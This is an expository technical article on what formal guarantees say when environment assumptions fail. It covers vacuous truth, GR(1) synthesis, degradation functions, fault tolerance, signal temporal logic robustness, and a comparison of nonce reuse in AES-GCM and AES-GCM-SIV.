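# What a formal guarantee still says when its assumptions partly fail

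## Conditional guarantees and what they leave unsaid

A formal guarantee is a statement about a system's behaviour that someone has proved mathematically rather than inferred from tests. Control engineers prove that an aircraft returns to level flight after a gust of wind, and designers of distributed databases prove that the machines still running agree on the order of transactions. Such proofs assume, for example, that the gust stays below a certain strength or that only so many of the machines fail.

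The system is the part of the world that the designer controls, and the environment is everything else, including weather, users and neighbouring components. An environment assumption is a condition on the environment that the proof relies on without proving. The guarantee is what the proof shows the system will do whenever that assumption holds, which makes it a conditional guarantee.

In *Robust Computation Tree Logic*, Nayak, Neider and colleagues (2022) call failures of environment assumptions inevitable, since designers often do not fully know the environment in which a system will run. A proof of "if assumption A holds, then guarantee G holds" stays valid when A fails, because it never depended on A being true. But it no longer gives any information about whether G holds.

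A hardware example illustrates the loss. Inside a chip, several components share a bus, a common set of wires for moving data. Components that can start a transfer are called masters, and a circuit called the arbiter decides which master may use the bus. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, use a version with two masters. The arbiter must eventually grant each master's request but never grant both masters at once. It must also grant nothing while a third party has the bus locked. The environment assumption is that the bus is never locked.

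### Statements about time

To prove anything about the arbiter, an engineer needs an exact record of what happened. A state lists which signals are on at one moment, and a trace is the whole sequence of states from the first step. Traces in this theory are infinite because an arbiter has no natural last step.

The usual language for statements about traces is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Always" (□) means at every step from now on, as a working freezer is always below zero. "Eventually" (◇) means at some step, now or later, as a parcel eventually arrives. The order matters when the two are combined. "Always eventually" (□◇) means that at every step the event happens then or later, so it happens infinitely often, as a traffic light is always eventually green. "Eventually always" (◇□) means that from some step on the condition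 holds for good. Fresh concrete is eventually always hard, but a traffic light is not eventually always green because it keeps turning red again.

Write r1 and r2 for the two masters' requests, g1 and g2 for the grants, and "free" for "the bus is not locked". The specification of the arbiter is then short:

| Part | In words | In LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The bus is never locked | □ free |
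| Service, master 1 | Every request by master 1 eventually gets a grant | □(r1 → ◇g1) |
| Service, master 2 | Every request by master 2 eventually gets a grant | □(r2 → ◇g2) |
| Lock rule | While the bus is locked, neither master has a grant | □(not free → (not g1 and not g2)) |
| Exclusion | The two masters never have a grant at the same time | □(not g1 or not g2) |

These requirements are of two kinds, and the difference matters once something goes wrong. Exclusion is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. The service requirements are liveness properties, which means that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the distinction its standard form. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, once the arbiter has granted both masters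 at step 7, exclusion has failed on that trace, whatever happens later. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. Even if master 1 has waited a million steps, the service requirement has not failed, because the grant may come at the next step.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "The program stops with the right answer" combines "the program never stops with a wrong answer" and "the program stops". Any requirement or assumption about a trace can therefore be split into these two kinds. An assumption such as "the bus is never locked" is a safety property, and it fails at the first step where the bus is locked. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that if the assumption is that the environment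 will eventually do something, nobody can observe its violation while the system is running, because the observer may not have waited long enough.

### What the implication permits

In logic, "if A, then G" means the same as "not A, or G". Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Being Correct Is Not Enough* that a specification of this form, with assumption A and guarantee G, is therefore true whenever A fails, and then gives no information about G. The implication excludes only one of the four combinations of A and G, the one in which the environment keeps the assumption and the system breaks the guarantee. A trace on which both fail counts as a success, just like a trace on which both hold.

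Suppose the bus is locked at the first step, perhaps because of a glitch at power-on, and is free at every step after that. The assumption "always free" is a single statement about the whole trace. One locked step makes it false, and because it is a safety property, no later step can make it true again. "Not A" therefore holds on this trace, and so does "not A, or G", no matter what the arbiter does.

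An arbiter that serves the two masters in turn until the first locked step, and then switches off all grants for good, is correct because every trace it can produce satisfies the conditional guarantee. An arbiter that responds to a locked step by granting both masters at once at every later step is also correct. The proof of correctness still covers both arbiters after the glitch at power-on, even though the first never serves either master and the second corrupts every transfer.

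The lock rule, which forbids grants while the bus is locked, is an even odder case because it has no effect on any trace. When the assumption holds, the bus is never locked, so the rule has nothing to forbid. Any trace with a locked step violates the assumption, and the implication then imposes no requirement. Yet a designer who reads the table would surely think the rule offers protection.

Georgescu and colleagues include the assumption because no arbiter can meet all the requirements in every environment without it. If the third party locked the bus for good just after a request, the arbiter could not grant that request without breaking the lock rule. After a single locked step, however, the arbiter could serve both masters normally and still meet every requirement in the table. The implication does not distinguish this harmless lock from the permanent one. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues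 make the same point with a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, a controller that stops serving all of them still satisfies its specification, even if it could have handled those particular planes without any loss of quality.

### Vacuous truth

Logicians call a statement vacuously true when it holds only because its condition never applies. "Every phone in this room is switched off" is vacuously true of a room without phones. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives a similar example for reactive systems. The property "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment" holds in any system where no request ever occurs, even one that cannot acknowledge anything.

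This is a practical problem for verification. A model checker is a program that examines every trace that a model of the system and its environment can produce. If a trace violates the specification, the tool returns it as a counterexample for an engineer to study. If no trace does, *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* notes that most tools return only the verdict, with no evidence of why the specification holds. If a mistake in the model meant that the bus was locked at the first step of every trace, the model checker would report success for any arbiter. That report would not be an error, because the tool looks for a trace in which the assumption is true and the guarantee is false, and none exists.

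Vacuous passes are common enough to matter. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote IBM researchers who found in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure is old and comes from one company's hardware, but it helped to start work on automatic detection. The basic test is to replace part of the specification. If no replacement changes the verdict, the specification is vacuous in that part. The arbiter's lock rule fails this test, because the conditional guarantee still holds for exactly the same arbiters when "neither master has a grant" is replaced by "both masters have a grant". According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a preprint on software that supervises AI agents, commercial model checkers now run vacuity checks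 as a standard step.

Those checks are of limited help with the locked step. They compare a specification with a model before anyone has built or switched on the system. If the model contains both locked and unlocked traces, the service requirements hold non-vacuously on the unlocked ones, so the check reports no problem, even though the requirements hold vacuously on every locked trace.

### Synthesis as a game, and the GR(1) form

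In reactive synthesis, an algorithm constructs the controller from the specification alone, whereas verification starts from an arbiter that somebody has designed. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) describes the task as a game between the system and the environment. At each step the environment picks the inputs, here the requests and the lock, and the system answers with the outputs, here the grants. Play continues for ever, and the system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the specification. A strategy is a rule that picks the outputs from what has happened so far. If some strategy wins against every possible environment, the specification is realizable and that strategy is the controller. Without the assumption, the arbiter's requirements are unrealizable, because the environment can win by raising a request and then locking the bus for ever.

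The gap in the implication is more dangerous in synthesized designs than in handwritten ones. A human engineer would probably build an arbiter that resumes service after a lock even if no proof required it, but a synthesis algorithm might not. In the construction of Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, the choice of output is "arbitrary" once the environment breaks its rules. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues add that an optimization step, such as one that reduces circuit size, may exploit this freedom.

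For specifications in full LTL, synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the specification in the worst case. Much practical work therefore uses a restricted form, generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Its core is an implication between two sets of "always eventually" statements:

(□◇p₁ and … and □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ and … and □◇qₙ)

If the environment brings about each condition p again and again, the system must bring about each condition q again and again. A GR(1) specification can also fix the initial states and express safety properties by restricting the moves of either side. The assumption that the bus is never locked restricts the environment, and exclusion restricts the system. The service requirement also fits the GR(1) form, because "every request by master 1 eventually gets a grant" is equivalent to "always eventually, master 1 has no request waiting".

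The number of steps the GR(1) algorithm needs grows with m, n and the square of the number of states. That was low enough for Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues to synthesize an arbiter for a real on-chip bus designed by ARM, in seconds for two masters and in about 21 hours for twelve. One of their assumptions, a typical p, is that the device answering a master always eventually signals that it is ready. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language for such systems, lists robotics and device drivers among other uses of GR(1).

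The winning strategy in a GR(1) game works through the conditions q₁ to qₙ in turn and starts again after the last. The system can also win by making the assumption fail, which it does by keeping the play forever in states where some assumed condition p does not hold. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises a win if no player gets injured and then injures one in the last few minutes. In their technical example, which is close to the arbiter, a master must keep making requests forever but may not repeat a request before it has received a grant, and the system must grant each request at the next step. A system that never grants anything makes it impossible for the master to meet both of its requirements, so the system is correct under the plain implication.

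GR(1) synthesis usually uses a stricter form of the implication, in which the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions. The system can then no longer break a safety guarantee now and count on the environment to violate an assumption later. This rules out the trick of withholding grants when a grant is due at the next step, but not when it is only due eventually, because no finite delay breaks that guarantee.

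For the two-master arbiter, the strict reading guarantees exclusion at every step before the first locked one. It adds nothing from that step on, so if the bus is locked at the start, it protects no steps at all. Anyone who relies on the arbiter after a glitch at power-on needs another theorem, proved alongside the implication, about the traces that the conditional guarantee leaves entirely open. That theorem might limit how long the masters wait once the bus is free again, or how many locked steps the arbiter can tolerate before it misses a request.

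## Graceful, brittle and threshold guarantees defined

A theorem about what the arbiter does after a locked step has to relate how far the environment broke the assumption to how far the system then fell short of the guarantee. Suppose the arbiter serves its two masters in turn, withholds grants while the bus is locked, and resumes as soon as the bus is free. If the bus is never locked, as the assumption requires, no master waits more than two steps. If the bus is locked for three steps in all, the longest possible wait rises to five, so a violation of three locked steps causes a loss of three extra steps of waiting.

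The degradation function, written g, records this relation for every amount of violation. Its definition needs one number for the violation, which is 0 when the assumption holds, and one for the loss, which is 0 when the guarantee holds. Then

g(e) = the worst loss over all environments whose violation is at most e.

For the arbiter that resumes service, g(e) = e. For the arbiter that switches off all grants at the first locked step, g(1) is infinite, because the masters wait forever. The proof of the conditional guarantee establishes only that g(0) = 0 for both arbiters.

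A larger allowance e only adds environments, so the worst case g(e) can never fall as e grows. Because g records the worst case, one locked step that happened to do no harm is no evidence that g(1) is small.

### Three shapes

Degradation is graceful if g(e) goes to zero as e goes to zero. For example, if a thermostat holds its sensor's reading at 20°C and the sensor is wrong by at most e degrees, the room is within e degrees of 20°C, so g(e) = e.

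The thermostat also meets a stronger condition: g(e) is at most k times e for some fixed number k, here 1. When both quantities are counts, k limits the number of system failures per environment failure, a ratio that some synthesis methods keep low. Not every graceful guarantee has such a k. If g(e) is the square root of e, a violation of 0.0001 can cause a loss of 0.01, which is a hundred times as large, and the ratio keeps growing as e shrinks. Halving the violation would then reduce the worst loss by only about 30%.

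A guarantee is brittle if g jumps at zero, so that even the smallest violation can cause some fixed loss. For example, suppose a lift climbs in one-centimetre steps and stops when its position sensor reads exactly 12 metres. If the sensor is off by a hundredth of a centimetre, no reading equals 12 metres, and the lift runs on to the end of the shaft, 3 metres higher.

A threshold guarantee holds in full up to a stated amount of violation and gives no assurance beyond it. For example, a data line might send 0 volts for a zero and 5 volts for a one, and its receiver might read anything below 2.5 volts as a zero. Noise of 2 volts then changes no bits, but noise of 3 volts can change every one. The table gives g for the three devices, with e in degrees, centimetres and volts respectively.

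| Device | g(0) | g(0.01) | g(1) | g(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat (graceful) | 0 | 0.01°C | 1°C | 3°C |
| Lift (brittle) | 0 | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| Data line (threshold) | 0 | 0 | 0 | every bit |

The data line also counts as graceful under the definition, because its g is zero for all small e. The limit at zero does not depend on how g behaves under large violations, where the thermostat and the data line differ. Threshold guarantees are common in distributed computing, where the assumption typically limits how many machines fail at once. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) note that such limits are sometimes exceeded in practice, and that the whole system can then become unavailable.

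These definitions also depend on how the loss and the violation are measured. If the loss can only be 0 (the guarantee holds) or 1 (it does not), then g can approach zero only by being zero for all small enough e, so every graceful guarantee is a threshold guarantee. A more gradual change requires a loss that can take values between 0 and 1. If the violation is a count, the smallest possible violation is 1, so "brittle" has to mean that g(1) is already large.

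### Four measures of a violation

The violation e can measure at least four things: the size of the departure from the assumption, its frequency or duration, the number of premises that fail, or the probability that any of them fails. The same event can be large by one of these measures and small by another.

Suppose an autopilot's proof assumes that gusts never exceed 15 metres per second. If the aircraft meets a single half-second gust of 40 metres per second on a ten-hour flight, the violation is large in size, at 25 metres per second over the limit, but tiny in duration, at about 0.001% of the flight. A steady wind of 16 metres per second exceeds the limit by only 1 metre per second, but does so for the whole flight. A controller that copes well with one of these violations may cope badly with the other.

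Counting the broken premises gives yet another result. The proof probably also assumes a working airspeed sensor, a working radio and a steady power supply. The violent gust breaks one premise, but a one-second power cut might break all the others. This count is the least reliable of the four measures because it depends on how someone wrote the assumptions. Joining two premises with "and" turns two failures into one without changing the environment.

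Unlike the other measures, which describe a single flight, probability describes a whole collection of possible flights. If one flight in a million meets such a gust, the violation is very small in probability, but the gust is just as strong for the aircraft that meets it.

Some premises have no natural measure of how far they are from being true. A proof may assume that a cable connects the sensor to the computer. An engineer can count the steps during which the cable is missing, but at each step it is either there or not. The error in a wrong specification is even harder to measure. Swapping two words turns "always eventually" into "eventually always", which is a very different requirement. The number of altered words is a poor guide to the harm, and it is hard to think of a better measure. For premises like these, the useful question is what the system does when the premise is false.

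### One repeated nonce, two encryption schemes

Two widely studied encryption schemes provide a real test of these definitions, because they rest on the same assumption but lose very different amounts of security when it fails. Both are forms of authenticated encryption, which keeps a message secret and attaches a tag that lets the recipient detect tampering. To encrypt a message, the sender needs a secret key and a value called a nonce. The environment assumption is that no nonce repeats under the same key.

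In AES-GCM, the scheme that dominated secure web connections when Böck, Zauner and colleagues (2016), in *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries*, examined it, the sender computes the tag from the encrypted message, a secret authentication key H and a secret mask M that depends on the nonce. For two messages of one block each, the tags are

T₁ = C₁·H² + L₁·H + M

T₂ = C₂·H² + L₂·H + M

where C is the encrypted block and L encodes the length. Anyone who intercepts the messages knows C, L and T. The mask normally hides H, but if both messages have the same nonce, they also have the same M. In this arithmetic, any block added to itself gives zero, so adding the two equations removes the mask:

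T₁ + T₂ = (C₁ + C₂)·H² + (L₁ + L₂)·H

H is now the only unknown in a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. Longer messages give a higher-degree equation with more candidates, though usually still only a few, and a second nonce repeat identifies the right one. With H, the attacker can forge messages that the recipient will accept as genuine. The cryptographer Antoine Joux described this attack in a comment on the April 2006 draft of the GCM standard from NIST, the US standards institute. He called it the "forbidden attack" because cryptanalysts normally assume that nonces are unique.

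The repeat also damages secrecy, since combining the two encrypted messages reveals how the originals differ. That direct leak affects only the messages that share a nonce, while the loss of H affects every message under the same key, including those with unique nonces.

In January 2016, Böck and colleagues scanned about 48 million internet addresses that offered secure web connections and found 184 devices that repeated nonces. Of these, 66 used one particular value twice at the start of a connection and then counted upwards correctly. This single violation per connection was enough to make a practical attack possible. The affected sites included several belonging to Visa.

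AES-GCM-SIV (Gueron, Langley and Lindell, 2019) changes the order of computation. The sender first computes the tag from the nonce and the unencrypted message, then uses that tag as the starting point for encryption. Different messages with the same nonce therefore get different tags and different starting points. Because identical messages with the same nonce produce identical output, an eavesdropper who sees a repeated nonce learns only whether the two messages were equal. That can still matter, for example if the message is a daily order to buy or sell, so Gueron and colleagues advise against deliberately using a fixed nonce.

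They also give message limits for heavier misuse, set to keep an attacker's advantage in telling encrypted messages from random bits at or below 2⁻³², about one in 4.3 billion. If no nonce occurs more than 256 times, a key can encrypt 2²⁹ messages of up to one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) each. If nonces may occur 1,024 times, the limit falls to 2²⁵. Allowing four times as much repetition therefore cuts the number of messages by a factor of sixteen at every message size they list.

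The assumption and the violation are the same in both schemes, so the assumption alone cannot make AES-GCM brittle. Brittleness depends on both the assumption and the design. AES-GCM-SIV is sturdier, but it has to process each message twice. Encryption therefore runs at about two-thirds of the speed of AES-GCM, and the sender cannot transmit the start of a message before reading the end.

The verdict on AES-GCM also depends on the measure. Its authenticity guarantee is brittle in the number of nonce repeats but graceful in the probability of a repeat, because the chance that a repeat exposes H is at most the chance that a repeat occurs. NIST's standard relies on this and, according to Packt's *GCM security*, requires the probability of a repeat to be no greater than 2⁻³². Real systems may not meet that condition. Böck and colleagues found about 70,000 devices that seemed to choose 64-bit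 nonces at random. With such nonces, the probability of a repeat is about 0.2% after 2²⁸ messages and 39% after 2³². A 39% chance of losing the authentication key is significant, even though one repeat in 4.3 billion messages is a negligible frequency.

### Masking, fail-safe and nonmasking tolerance

Research on fault tolerance also studies what a program does when something goes wrong, but its basic definitions don't measure how much is lost. Arora and Gouda (1993), in *Closure and convergence*, define tolerance by two conditions. Closure means that faults may push a program out of its legal states but never out of a certain larger set of states. Convergence means that once the faults stop, the program returns to its legal states.

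*Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (Gärtner, 1999) gives a minimal example. A program switches a variable x back and forth between 1 and 2, and a fault can set x to 0. The programmer adds a rule that changes 0 to 1. The legal values are 1 and 2, and the larger set, called the fault span, is 0, 1 and 2. If something set x to 7, the program would be outside the fault span and no guarantee would apply. In this respect, tolerance resembles a threshold guarantee, except that the boundary is a set of states rather than an amount.

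In *Detectors and Correctors*, Arora and Kulkarni (1998) distinguish three types of tolerance by which part of the specification survives a fault. The arbiter can illustrate all three if we treat a temporary lock on the bus as the fault.

| Type | Until the program has recovered | After that | Arbiter of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The whole specification holds | The whole specification holds | Withholds grants during the lock, then resumes service |
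| Fail-safe | The safety properties hold | The safety properties hold, but liveness may be gone for good | Switches off all grants for good |
| Nonmasking | Nothing is certain | The whole specification holds | Grants both masters at once for a few steps, then works normally |

An arbiter that responds to a lock by granting both masters at every later step belongs to none of these types. Arora and Kulkarni also show that fail-safe programs need detectors, nonmasking programs need correctors, and masking programs need both. A detector checks whether a condition is true, and a corrector restores the condition when it is false.

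These definitions assume that only finitely many faults occur, since in general no program can guarantee progress if faults continue forever. They put no limit on the damage from each fault, so a nonmasking program that takes a million steps to recover from one fault is still nonmasking tolerant. Similarly, the masking arbiter makes a master wait three extra steps after a three-step lock, but this does not count as a loss because the specification requires only that the wait end eventually.

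### Self-stabilization

Dijkstra (1974) had already studied an extreme form of recovery in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*. A system is self-stabilizing if it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves from any starting state. In the later terminology, this is nonmasking tolerance with a fault span that contains every state.

His first construction is a ring of machines that pass around a privilege, which could be permission to use a shared bus. In a legitimate state, exactly one machine has the privilege. Each machine stores a number and can read only its left neighbour's. With three machines, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 are enough. The first machine has the privilege if its number equals its neighbour's, and it moves by adding 1 to its number, with 2 going back to 0. Each of the others has the privilege if its number differs from its neighbour's, and it moves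 by copying that neighbour's number.

Starting from 0, 0, 0, only the first machine has the privilege (its left neighbour is the last machine, since they form a ring). It moves, and the numbers become 1, 0, 0. Now only the second machine has the privilege, and after its move only the third. Suppose a fault then changes the numbers to 0, 2, 1. The second and third machines both have the privilege, which the exclusion rule forbids. If the second machine moves first, the result is 0, 0, 1, and if the third moves first, it is 0, 2, 2. In both cases, exactly one machine has the privilege again, although no machine detected an error.

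Self-stabilization thus guarantees full service eventually, however badly a fault has scrambled the stored numbers, provided the machines keep following their rules. It does not guarantee exclusion in the meantime. The definition also does not require the system to recover faster from a small corruption than from a large one, so a self-stabilizing system need not degrade gracefully in the sense of g.

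### A weaker guarantee for each weaker set of assumptions

In *Specifying graceful degradation*, Herlihy and Wing (1991) describe graceful degradation using a relaxation lattice rather than a distance. The lattice is a family of specifications, one for each set of constraints, ordered so that stronger sets of constraints go with more restrictive specifications.

For the arbiter, the constraints might be that the bus is never locked and that the arbiter's record of whose turn it is stays intact. If both hold, the arbiter could guarantee exclusion and a wait of at most two steps. If only the record constraint holds, it could guarantee exclusion and a wait of at most two unlocked steps. If only the bus constraint holds, it could guarantee exclusion and eventual service, perhaps out of turn. If neither holds, it might guarantee only exclusion. Each guarantee applies while its own constraints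 hold, so the lattice covers behavior during a violation as well as after it.

This approach works for the missing cable, because "the cable is missing" can be one of the cases. It also allows for permanent damage. In *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation*, Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka (2019) object to the usual focus on recovery because returning to the original specification may sometimes be impossible.

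The drawback is that somebody must decide what the system should do in each case, and ten independent constraints already give 1,024 combinations. The lattice also doesn't distinguish small violations from large ones. One locked step and a thousand locked steps both falsify "the bus is never locked", so they lead to the same weaker guarantee.

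## Measuring distance from violation in signal temporal logic

Engineers can tell small violations from large ones when an assumption is about a physical quantity such as wind speed. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a language for statements about such quantities. It has rules for computing a number from a statement and a trace.

According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), STL extends LTL to traces that are signals (real-valued quantities that vary continuously over time) and adds explicit time limits to the temporal operators. For example, "always[0,10] (x ≤ 5)" means that x stays at or below 5 for the next 10 seconds, and "eventually[0,10] (x ≥ 5)" means that x is at least 5 at some moment in those 10 seconds.

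### The robustness value

The robustness value of a trace measures the margin by which the trace satisfies the specification, if the value is positive, or violates it, if the value is negative. Researchers have proposed several versions, and the one below is still the most common in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

| Statement | Robustness value |
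|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| x ≤ c | c − x |
| not P | minus the value of P |
| P and Q | the smaller of the two values |
| P or Q | the larger of the two values |
| always P, over an interval | the smallest value of P in the interval |
| eventually P, over an interval | the largest value of P in the interval |

"And" takes the smaller value because one failed part makes the whole statement false. "Always" is an "and" over every moment in the interval, and "eventually" is an "or" over the same moments.

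Suppose the specification is that x stays at or below 5 for 10 seconds, and x peaks at 4.2. The margin at the peak is 5 − 4.2 = 0.8, and it is at least as large at every other moment, so the robustness value is 0.8. If x had peaked at 5.3, the value would be −0.3. If the specification also required x to reach 4 at some moment, the peak of 4.2 would give that requirement a value of 4.2 − 4 = 0.2, and the full specification would take the smaller of the two values, 0.2.

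A formula whose value is exactly zero may be either true or false. Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, gives the example of a signal x that equals 5. The statement "x ≥ 5" is true and its negation is false, but both have the value 0.

### Signals that must get the same verdict

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proved that if a trace has a nonzero robustness value, every signal whose distance from it is less than the size of that value gets the same verdict. They worked with metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and defined the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any moment. In the example with the peak of 4.2, any signal that stays less than 0.8 away from the trace also stays below 5 for the 10 seconds.

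For simple thresholds, if sensor noise changes x by at most 0.7 at every moment, each margin also changes by at most 0.7. When every number in a list changes by at most 0.7, the smallest and largest values also change by at most 0.7. Negation only reverses the sign. None of the rules can therefore magnify the change, so a value that starts at 0.8 cannot fall below 0.1. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) uses the same argument, one rule at a time, for more general margins.

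The theorem concerns changes in the signal, whatever their cause. To apply it to a disturbance such as wind, an engineer also needs a bound on how far the disturbance can move the signal. If that bound is smaller than the robustness value, the signal still satisfies the specification under every such disturbance.

Fainekos and Pappas used the same idea to deal with gaps in measurements. A test records a signal only at certain moments, but the requirement usually covers the time in between too. Suppose the signal cannot move further between two samples than its computed distance from violation, and the samples are close enough together for the time limits in the specification. Then a positive verdict on the samples also holds for the continuous signal.

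The computed value is only a lower bound on the true distance to a different verdict. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that is always 0 and the specification "always, x is between −1 and 2, or x is between −2 and 1". The signal violates this only if it leaves the combined range from −2 to 2, so the true distance is 2. But the first part has value 1 because x is 1 above its lower limit, and the second has value 1 because x is 1 below its upper limit. The computed value is the larger of the two, which is 1. This is too low because the smallest change that breaks the first part moves x down, while the smallest change that breaks the second moves x up, and no signal can do both at the same moment.

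The gap can even be infinite. No signal can violate "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0", so the true distance from violation is infinite, but the formula's computed value at x = 0 is 0.

"And" doesn't have this problem, because breaking the part that takes the smallest change to break also breaks the whole. Fainekos and Pappas proved that the value is exact when a trace satisfies a specification that combines its basic statements using only "and" and "always", or violates one that uses only "or" and "eventually". In other cases the tube may be smaller than necessary, but it is never too large.

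### Errors in timing

A thermometer's readings may fall far outside the tube if they are correct but five minutes late, even though the delay is harmless. Donzé and Maler (2010) therefore proposed measuring robustness in time as well as in value. Robustness in time is the largest time shift that leaves the verdict unchanged. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) developed this measure further.

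The tolerance to time shifts depends on whether all the signals shift together. Suppose a passenger needs two trains to be at the platform together between 11:30 and 12:30. The first is there from 12:00 to 12:10, and the second from 12:06 to 12:15. If both run equally late, they can be delayed by up to 24 minutes and still meet this requirement. If each can be early or late independently, the tolerance is only 2 minutes, because the first could leave 2 minutes early, at 12:08, just as the second arrives 2 minutes late. Rodionova and colleagues proved that the tolerance for common shifts is never smaller than the tolerance for independent ones. The tolerance for common shifts is also easier to compute when designing a controller.

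Real disturbances often affect value and timing at once. Schön and Lindemann (2026) point out in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* that computing the two tolerances separately and reporting them as a pair is too optimistic. Suppose a sterilizer must reach at least 120°C at some moment between minute 10 and minute 20. It peaks at 123°C at minute 15, and the temperature is one degree lower for every minute before or after the peak. The sterilizer can run 3 degrees too cool or 8 minutes late and still meet the requirement, but not both. If it runs 8 minutes late, it is at exactly 120°C at minute 20, so running any cooler would violate the requirement.

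Schön and Lindemann's solution is to report every pair of tolerances that hold at the same time and where neither can be raised without lowering the other. For the sterilizer, in whole minutes, these pairs are 3 degrees with 5 minutes, 2 with 6, 1 with 7, and 0 with 8. Because the full set is usually hard to compute, they also give methods that find a smaller but safe set.

### Why a broken assumption raises the score

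"If A, then G" means "not A, or G", so the robustness value of a conditional guarantee is the larger of G's value and the negative of A's value.

For example, the designer of a heating system might prove that the room never falls below 18°C if it is never colder than −10°C outside. The table gives the values for three days.

| Day | Coldest outside | Value of assumption | Coldest in room | Value of guarantee | Value of implication |
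|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0°C | 10 | 19°C | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly too cold | −11°C | −1 | 17.5°C | −0.5 | 1 |
| Extremely cold | −40°C | −30 | 5°C | −13 | 30 |

The day with a room at 5°C gets by far the best score. If the room had fallen to −20°C, the score would still be 30. The calculation is correct, because the weather would have to be 30 degrees warmer before the implication could become false. But the score measures how far the weather is from meeting the assumption, and a designer who wants graceful degradation needs to know how cold the room gets. *A Science of CPS Robustness* proposes a logic with five truth values, meant to redefine implication so that small violations of the assumption lead to at most small violations of the guarantee.

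A simple remedy within STL is to keep the two values separate. The violation e is how far the assumption's value is below zero, and the loss is how far the guarantee's value is below zero. The slightly cold day has a violation of 1 and a loss of 0.5, and the extremely cold day has a violation of 30 and a loss of 13. The degradation function must therefore satisfy g(1) ≥ 0.5 and g(30) ≥ 13, which the value of the implication alone would not show.

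### Separating the input from the output

The same defect can mislead engineers even when the environment does make a request and the system ignores it. Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues (2019), in *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, consider a system that must answer each request with a grant within 2 time units. A request or a grant counts only when its signal reaches at least 4:

always (req ≥ 4 → eventually[0,2] (gnt ≥ 4))

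In their test, the request signal rises to 5 but the grant signal never rises above 1. The response misses its threshold by 3, so an engineer would expect the value −3. But the value at the moment of the request is the larger of minus the value of "req ≥ 4", which is −1, and the value of the grant part, which is −3. The whole trace also has the value −1. The smallest change that would satisfy the specification is to lower the request signal by 1 so that no request occurs. The value measures that change, so a worse response would not affect it.

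Ferrère and colleagues fix this by declaring which signals are inputs and which are outputs, and computing two values. One of these, output robustness, measures how far the output could change, with the input held fixed, before the verdict changed. To compute it, they give each true statement about the input the value +∞ and each false one −∞, and leave the output margins unchanged. In the example, "req ≥ 4" is true, so its value is +∞, which becomes −∞ when negated. The larger of −∞ and −3 is −3, as the engineer expected.

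Input vacuity measures how far the input could change before the output began to matter. To calculate it, the inputs keep their ordinary margins and every statement about the output gets the value 0. In the example, the input vacuity is the larger of −1 and 0, which is 0, so the input alone does not decide the verdict. If requests had reached only 2, the input vacuity would be 2. The output robustness would be +∞, because no grant signal could violate the specification.

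In the table of the four cases, k stands for a positive number, which may differ between the columns.

| Output robustness | Input vacuity | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ | +k | Vacuously true | Requests reach only 2 |
| +k | 0 | Non-vacuously true | Requests reach 5, grants reach 6 in time |
| −k | 0 | Non-vacuously false | Requests reach 5, grants reach only 1 |
| −∞ | −k | Vacuously false | Requests reach 9, and the specification also forbids any above 8 |

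An engine model illustrates the first case. Its specification says that after the driver moves the accelerator pedal by more than 10 degrees, the ratio of air to fuel must stay within 1% of 14.7 for 2 seconds. In one simulation, the pedal moved only 9.95 degrees, so the requirement never applied. The ratio peaked at 14.767 and the standard value was 0.08, which could be mistaken for a real safety margin. From the output robustness of +∞ and the input vacuity of 0.05, the engineer can see that the test should be repeated with a slightly larger pedal movement.

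However, output robustness does not provide a degradation function. On both cold days in the heating example, the weather assumption is false, so the output robustness is +∞ whether the room is at 17.5°C or 5°C. Ferrère and colleagues' measures show that the specification no longer constrains the system, but one must still evaluate the guarantee on its own to find out how far the temperature fell short of it.

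### Mixed units

The rules also compare margins in different units. In the engine example, the pedal angle is in degrees and the ratio has no unit, but "or" takes the larger number. Ferrère and colleagues tested the effect with falsification, a search for an input that makes the value negative and so reveals a violation. With the angle in degrees, searches guided by the standard value and by output robustness found the same violation. The researchers then expressed the angle in revolutions, so 10 degrees became 0.028. The engine and the requirement were unchanged, but the standard value stayed at 0.028 in all 100 iterations and could not guide the search. The search guided by output robustness found a violation after 88 iterations.

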